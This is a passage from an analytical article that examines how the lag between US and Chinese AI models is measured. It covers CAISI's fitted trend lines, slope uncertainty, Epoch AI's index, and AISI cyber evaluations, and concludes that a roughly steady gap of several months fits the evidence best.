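Now the US speeds up to 50 points a month. China continues at 30 for another eight months, so the score gap grows by 20 points a month, to 400. Then China speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. Throughout this period, China's best model is as good as the best US model of eight months earlier.

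The table compares this case with three others. The diverging lines cover one year.

| Case | Monthly gain | Score gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines | US 50, China 50 | stays at 400 points | stays at 8 months |
| Diverging lines | US 50, China 35 | grows from 400 to 580 | grows from 8 to 11.6 months |
| China speeds up eight months after the US | each from 30 to 50 | grows from 240 to 400 | stays at 8 months |
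| Both speed up at the same time | each from 30 to 50 | stays at 240 | shrinks from 8 to 4.8 months |

The claim that China is "falling further behind" is fully right when the lines diverge, because both the gap in capability and the lag in time grow. When China repeats a US speed-up eight months later, the gap between the newest models' capabilities grows, but the lag in time does not. When both countries speed up together, the vertical gap between their lines on a chart of scores stays the same, although China's lag shrinks by more than three months.

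A company choosing between today's best US and Chinese models cares about the score gap, because it measures how many more tasks the US model can solve. The time gap is more useful to a government that wants to know how soon a capability available in the US will reach China.

### Straight lines can turn a steady lag into a growing one

The case in which China follows a US speed-up also shows how a chart like CAISI's could mislead. Suppose the US gained 30 points a month for eight months, then 50 a month for the next eight. If China followed exactly eight months behind, it would have gained 30 a month for all 16 months, because its own speed-up wouldn't have started yet.

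If each country's models are spread evenly over the period, least squares gives slopes of 40 for the US and 30 for China. The horizontal distance between the fitted lines grows from about five months at the start to about nine at the end, even though the true lag was eight months throughout.

Something like this may have happened, because the US frontier rose much faster after Opus 4.6 than in the six months before it. scaling01 warns that fitted lines hide breaks in a trend, and identifies two possible breaks in the past five years: the arrival of reasoning models in the third quarter of 2024 and, more debatably, the take-off of agentic models with Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If CAISI's May lines started at o1, as its July lines did, they largely avoid the first break but span the second. A similar speed-up in Chinese models eight months after November 2025 would have come in July 2026, too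 late for the May chart.

The research firm SemiAnalysis goes further and rejects the single trend line. It divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, each starting with a breakthrough at a leading laboratory, and argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. If that is right, a trend line that ends early in an era will tend to show a widening gap, and one that ends later may show a narrowing one. The same problem arises when comparing countries, since most of the leading closed models are American and the Chinese models in CAISI's comparison are open.

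### Could the chart establish a trend at all?

In May, CAISI gave error bars for the models' scores but no margin of error for either slope. The slopes would be uncertain even if CAISI knew every score precisely, because the scores don't fall exactly on a line.

A rough calculation shows how uncertain they could be. For two separately fitted lines whose models scatter equally widely, the 95% margin on the difference between the slopes is

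margin = t* × σ̂ × √(1/S_US + 1/S_PRC)

σ̂ is again the typical scatter around a line. S is the sum of the squared distances, in months, between each model's release date and its country's average release date, so a line's slope is more reliable if the line includes more models or covers a longer time. The factor t* comes from a standard statistical table and is larger when there are few models.

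If the Chinese line consists of the five models on which CAISI had published evaluations by May (R1, R1-0528, V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro), their release dates give an S of about 128. If the US line has eight models spread evenly over 16 months, its S is about 219. If models are also typically 60 points above or below their line, then with t* at 2.26, the margin is about 15 points a month.

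That is as large as the difference between the illustrative slopes of 50 and 35. In this example, the chart would be only just consistent with equal progress, even though the US line looks much steeper. More Chinese models or less scatter would make the evidence stronger. CAISI may have had either, but it didn't publish the number of points on the lines or the scatter around them.

### How much depends on the newest models

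V4 Pro has an unusually large influence on the Chinese slope in this example because it came out more than five months after Kimi K2 Thinking, the next-newest of the five. Every 50 points added to its score would raise the slope by about three points a month.

The dispute over CAISI's benchmarks therefore also affects the trend. If V4 Pro had scored 199 points higher, matching Opus 4.6 as DeepSeek's own tests suggest it does, a Chinese slope of 35 points a month would rise to about 47, close to the US slope of 50. The lag would then grow by about 0.05 months each month instead of 0.3. The three benchmarks that Brand and Lambert blamed for V4 Pro's low score could therefore also account for most of any apparent widening of the gap.

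The newest US model also affects the slope. Without GPT-5.5, the three-model US line from the earlier example would rise by 33 points a month instead of about 50. The effect would be smaller on CAISI's full line, which includes older models. Still, a chart that ends just after a big US release will make the US line look steeper than one that ends just before it.

### Were important Chinese models missing?

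In the thread that enraged_camel started, the commenter ilia-a objected that the result seemed to leave out GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two other recent Chinese models. CAISI's results table doesn't include them. They may still be on the chart, since CAISI didn't list its 35 models.

Leaving them out probably made little difference to the end of the Chinese line. McGuire judged that both performed about as well as V4 on most public benchmarks. Adding two points close to V4 Pro in date and score would hardly move the line, though it would make the end more reliable.

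This reply relies on public benchmarks, which weakens it, because V4 Pro did worst on tests that include private ones. A rival could match V4 Pro on the public tests and beat it on PortBench. The July results make that less likely for GLM-5.1, because its successor GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, slightly below V4 Pro's 43.8%. However, GLM-5.2 did better on CTF-Archive-Diamond, scoring 39.3% against an estimated 32% for V4 Pro. CAISI has published no capability score for Kimi K2.6.

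Models missing from the middle of the period could matter more for the slope. CAISI published no evaluation of a Chinese model released between Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026. If it also had no unpublished results from those months, V4 Pro's score largely determines the position of the recent part of the line. Adding a strong Chinese model from early in the period would raise the start of the line, flatten the slope and make the gap appear to grow faster, which is the opposite of what adding a strong recent model would do.

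### What CAISI's older results add

CAISI's earlier evaluations allow a crude check that doesn't depend on the trend lines. GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 came out in August 2025, and GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro came out in April 2026. Four benchmarks cover both pairs. The table gives the US model's lead on each in percentage points, and then converted directly into points on CAISI's capability scale.

| Benchmark | Lead in 2025, percentage points | Lead in 2026, percentage points | Lead in 2025, scale points | Lead in 2026, scale points |
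|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 8.2 | 7.4 | 59 | 74 |
| GPQA | 7.6 | 5.1 | 95 | 141 |
| SMT 2025 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 101 | 213 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 14.3 | 2.9 | 206 | infinite |

On all four benchmarks, the US lead shrank when measured in percentage points but grew when measured in odds. The two measures give different results because all the models' scores moved closer to 100%. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 failed 1.3% of the time and V4 Pro failed 4.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 led by only three percentage points, but V4 Pro failed more than three times as often.

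These changes are weak evidence of a trend in either direction. GPT-5.5's result on SMT 2025 corresponds to less than one wrong answer in 58 problems, so one more mistake would greatly reduce its lead in odds. CAISI may also have changed its set-up between the two rounds. The benchmarks with the widest gaps in May, PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, don't appear in CAISI's table of earlier results, so the published results don't show whether the US lead in those skills has grown since 2025.

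### A test that CAISI could have reported

The shaded bands CAISI described in July offer a way to test whether the gap is growing. Each band contains the plausible straight lines for one country. If a line with the US slope fits inside the Chinese band at some height, the Chinese results are compatible with progress at the US rate, and a steeper US line on the chart doesn't establish that the gap is growing.

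A complete test would also account for uncertainty in the US slope, for example with a confidence interval on 1 − d/b, the monthly change in the lag. CAISI has the scores and dates needed to calculate this interval but did not publish one in May or July.

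## What do other and later measurements show?

Most other estimates of the gap from 2026 are shorter than eight months. They are hard to compare directly with CAISI's figure because they cover different models and tasks and count the months differently.

DeepSeek put V4 Pro three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that Chinese models had trailed US ones by seven months on average since 2023. It later compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, and found a lag of four months for January to May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking skills and reported a lag of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

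Two estimates came later. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry measured GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.ai had launched in August.

| Source | Date | Models compared | Tasks | Method | Result |
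|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | Benchmarks in the ECI | Match on the index, repeated for each day | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 Pro and the frontier | Developer's own comparison | Developer's estimate | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 Pro and US models | 16 benchmarks | Capability scores over time | About 8 months |
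| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Benchmarks in the ECI | Daily match with a statistical test | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | 15 benchmarks | Match with GPT-5.2 | About 6 months (implied) |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | Short hacking tasks and simulated networks | Match with an older closed model | 4 to 7 months |
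| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models | Preliminary ECI results | Nearest US models above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | METR's tasks, ranked by length | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| Barry | By November 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber benchmarks | Match on Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

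All of these measurements use public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, argues that this understates the US lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. The article suggests adding two months, but this is a personal guess.

### How Epoch AI's index differs from CAISI's scores

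Epoch AI's index also comes from item response theory, but it treats a whole benchmark as if it were one exam question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, gives the formula

benchmark score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks gets a shallow slope, because scores on it rise slowly as models improve. CAISI estimates a difficulty for every task, without slopes, so it needs task-level results, whereas Epoch AI can work from published percentages.

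This lets Epoch AI cover far more models. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, where different models often ran in different agent programs. CAISI ran its tests itself under common conditions. It also gave each domain equal weight, while the paper's fit counts each benchmark score once, so domains with more benchmarks have more influence.

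Epoch AI's index and CAISI's estimate also differ in how much they rely on public tests. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Its index may therefore overstate how well Chinese models perform. CAISI's use of held-out tests may partly explain why it found a longer lag.

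### When does the clock start?

Epoch AI compares the two countries by taking the best Chinese score on each day and working out how much earlier the US frontier was at that level. It treats scores within one point as equal and averages the gap over all days.

The average lag over a period is longer than the lag measured when a model is released. If a Chinese model is six months behind on the day it comes out and its successor arrives three months later, the lag grows to nine months in between and averages 7.5 months. CAISI measured V4 Pro when it was new, so its eight-month estimate includes little of this growth.

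The gap also varied widely around the average. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was at least eight months. CAISI reported a similar gap the following May.

The starting date of the count can matter even more. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, four days before V4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above GPT-5's 150, though with a wide margin of error. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the first US model clearly above Kimi K2.6 on the index was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in November. Kimi K2.6 is 8.4 months behind if the count starts at GPT-5's release and 5.0 months behind if it starts at Gemini 3 Pro's.

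The longer figure is the time since US developers reached roughly that level, and the shorter figure is the time since they surpassed it. CAISI measured the first kind of gap when it matched V4 Pro to GPT-5.

Epoch AI describes its method as finding when the US frontier was last no better than the Chinese model, which suggests the second kind. But its published minimum of four months fits the first kind better. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-mini but only one month after the full o1, which had a clearly higher score in Epoch AI's data. If Epoch AI had counted from the day o1 appeared, the minimum should have been about one month. So for its seven-month average, Epoch AI probably counted in much the same way as CAISI did for its match.

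The four-month figure for open-weight models is based on a more lenient rule. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. An open model that is probably slightly worse can meet that standard. When Epoch AI required its best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

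A third way to estimate the lag from the same data is to divide the average gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain. Open models were on average 8 points behind closed ones (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, which gives a lag of about seven months. The same index therefore gives four, six or seven months for the same period, depending on the method.

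### CAISI's match for GLM-5.2

In July, CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June. Its match with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, implies a lag of 6.1 months, although CAISI didn't give a figure itself.

The two Chinese models, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, have very similar results, although the estimated lag fell by two months in the seven weeks between them. GLM-5.2 scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks they share and lower on PortBench and PUMaC 2024. With equal weight for each domain, GLM-5.2 averages 69.5% and V4 Pro 67.3%. Most of that difference comes from CTF-Archive-Diamond, where V4 Pro's score is an estimate.

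A lead of about two percentage points is thin evidence for moving the match from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, a difference of four months of US progress. The change of tests may explain part of the move, because the benchmarks CAISI lists for the July chart don't include abstract reasoning puzzles, and V4 Pro did badly on those in May.

The matches are also approximate. V4 Pro may have been a little better than GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 a little worse than GPT-5.2. If so, the true difference would be less than four months. CAISI could have resolved much of this uncertainty by stating which US model V4 Pro matched on the July benchmarks. Without that information, the fall from eight months to six is weak evidence that China was catching up.

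### Hacking skills

The evidence on cyber is better, because two institutes tested the same Chinese models separately. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. It also performed like Opus 4.6 on CAISI's cyber benchmarks.

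On these tasks, V4 Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens per task, and found the same matching models. The token limit is therefore unlikely to have caused the short lags.

AISI also tested models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best cyber models even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test must be more than about seven months. That is outside AISI's headline range and close to CAISI's overall figure.

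Long attacks may show a longer lag because they require planning as well as hacking skill. When a model got stuck, AISI could not tell which of the two it lacked. AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because there are few of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average in a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models completed it in six and seven.

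On ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best US models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The other models' scores draw on a wider range of hacking tasks. If Kimi K3 is better or worse at those tasks than at writing exploits, its position on the chart is wrong by an unknown amount. The assessment gives no lag in months. ExploitBench scores also depend somewhat on the set-up. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published about two weeks earlier, gave that model a different score, 21.4%, and neither document explains the difference.

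Barry's later result for GLM-5.3 shows how a lag can lengthen again. AISI described the April releases of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. After such a jump, the lag grows gradually for as long as Chinese models stay below the new level. For example, if they reach the US level of February 2026 in June and are still there in August, their lag grows from four months to six. GLM-5.3 launched in August with a lag of six to seven months, which would put it at the US level of January or February, below the April jump.

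### The length of tasks

According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla estimated from METR's data that closed models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reach the same level about four months later.

Mozilla also estimated that the task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month (5.5/3.9 − 1), and open models would overtake closed ones in less than a year. Two fitted trends are weak evidence for that forecast, and scaling01 estimates that the doubling time for AI models' software tasks is about four months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

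### Why a gap of 3% can still be many months

Some of the most widely reported comparisons are percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% between the best US and Chinese models. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% on the public benchmark LiveBench, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score.

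To convert a difference in score into months, an analyst has to know how fast the leader's score is rising:

time lag ≈ difference in score / leader's gain per month

A difference of 2.3 points on LiveBench equals nearly five months if the best US score rises by half a point a month, but only a little more than one month if it rises by two points a month. Bloomberg's 3% is compatible with both.

In CAISI's results, US models improved much faster on some tests than on others. Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 and scored about four percentage points higher on GPQA-Diamond than GPT-5 had in CAISI's December table. GPT-5.5 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.6 and scored 16 points higher on ARC-AGI-2. Progress on GPQA-Diamond is slow partly because scores are already close to the maximum.

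Percentages are even less informative on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Epoch AI fixed GPT-5 at 150 points, so its 8-point gap between open and closed models is about 5% of GPT-5.5's 158. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the same gap would be 14%, but it would still represent about seven months of frontier progress. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro is 37% below GPT-5.5, with a lag of about eight months. Elo-style ratings, which are based on which of two answers people prefer, have the same problem. A lead of 2.7% on a rating of 1,500 is about 40 points, which means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 56% of the time, but this doesn't show how many months the weaker model needs to catch up.

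The gap between US and Chinese models can change quickly, as scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index show. In August the index combined nine tests, including agent tasks, programming and science questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61. By November the best US model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

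The gap on the index grew from 3 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis had changed its tests between the two measurements. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 47 doesn't mean it was worse than Kimi K3, because the two models were scored on different versions of the index. The US lead may well have grown too, since Anthropic and other US companies had released stronger models. The published totals don't show how much of the change came from each cause.

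Tom's Hardware also described a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence", citing Epoch AI. That figure matches Barry's result, which covers only cyber. The article projects that the gap could widen to nine months if US companies stop Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs.

### Is the gap narrowing?

For short hacking tasks, the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI measured it at six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, and at four or five months for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. This is the clearest trend in these results because one institute measured both periods, although it didn't publish the earlier tests in detail. Barry's figure suggests that the lag had stopped shrinking or started to grow by the autumn, but it comes from a different index. No comparable earlier figure exists for long attacks.

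In the summer, Chinese models came very close to US models on everyday programming and agent work. After Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the US lead might have collapsed, and contrasted the model's high rankings with CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that open models were closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek R1. But rankings change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new US models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

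On LiveBench, by contrast, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell from 15% early in the same year to 9% in May and 3% in October. Part of that fall may come from scores bunching near the top of the test. The fall also depends on one Chinese model, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

The results for general capability show no clear trend. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open-weight models is slightly longer than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. scaling01 fitted trend lines to the ECI and got a lag of 6.1 months in July 2026, and the Chinese line rose too slowly ever to meet the US one. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method gave a lag of 2.9 months and projected that China would overtake the US in late 2027. The ECI is the better guide to general capability because it covers a wider mix of tests and accounts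 for their difficulty. A change of models, tests or counting rules could explain both the small increase in Epoch AI's average and the fall in CAISI's estimate from eight months to six, so a roughly steady gap fits the evidence best.
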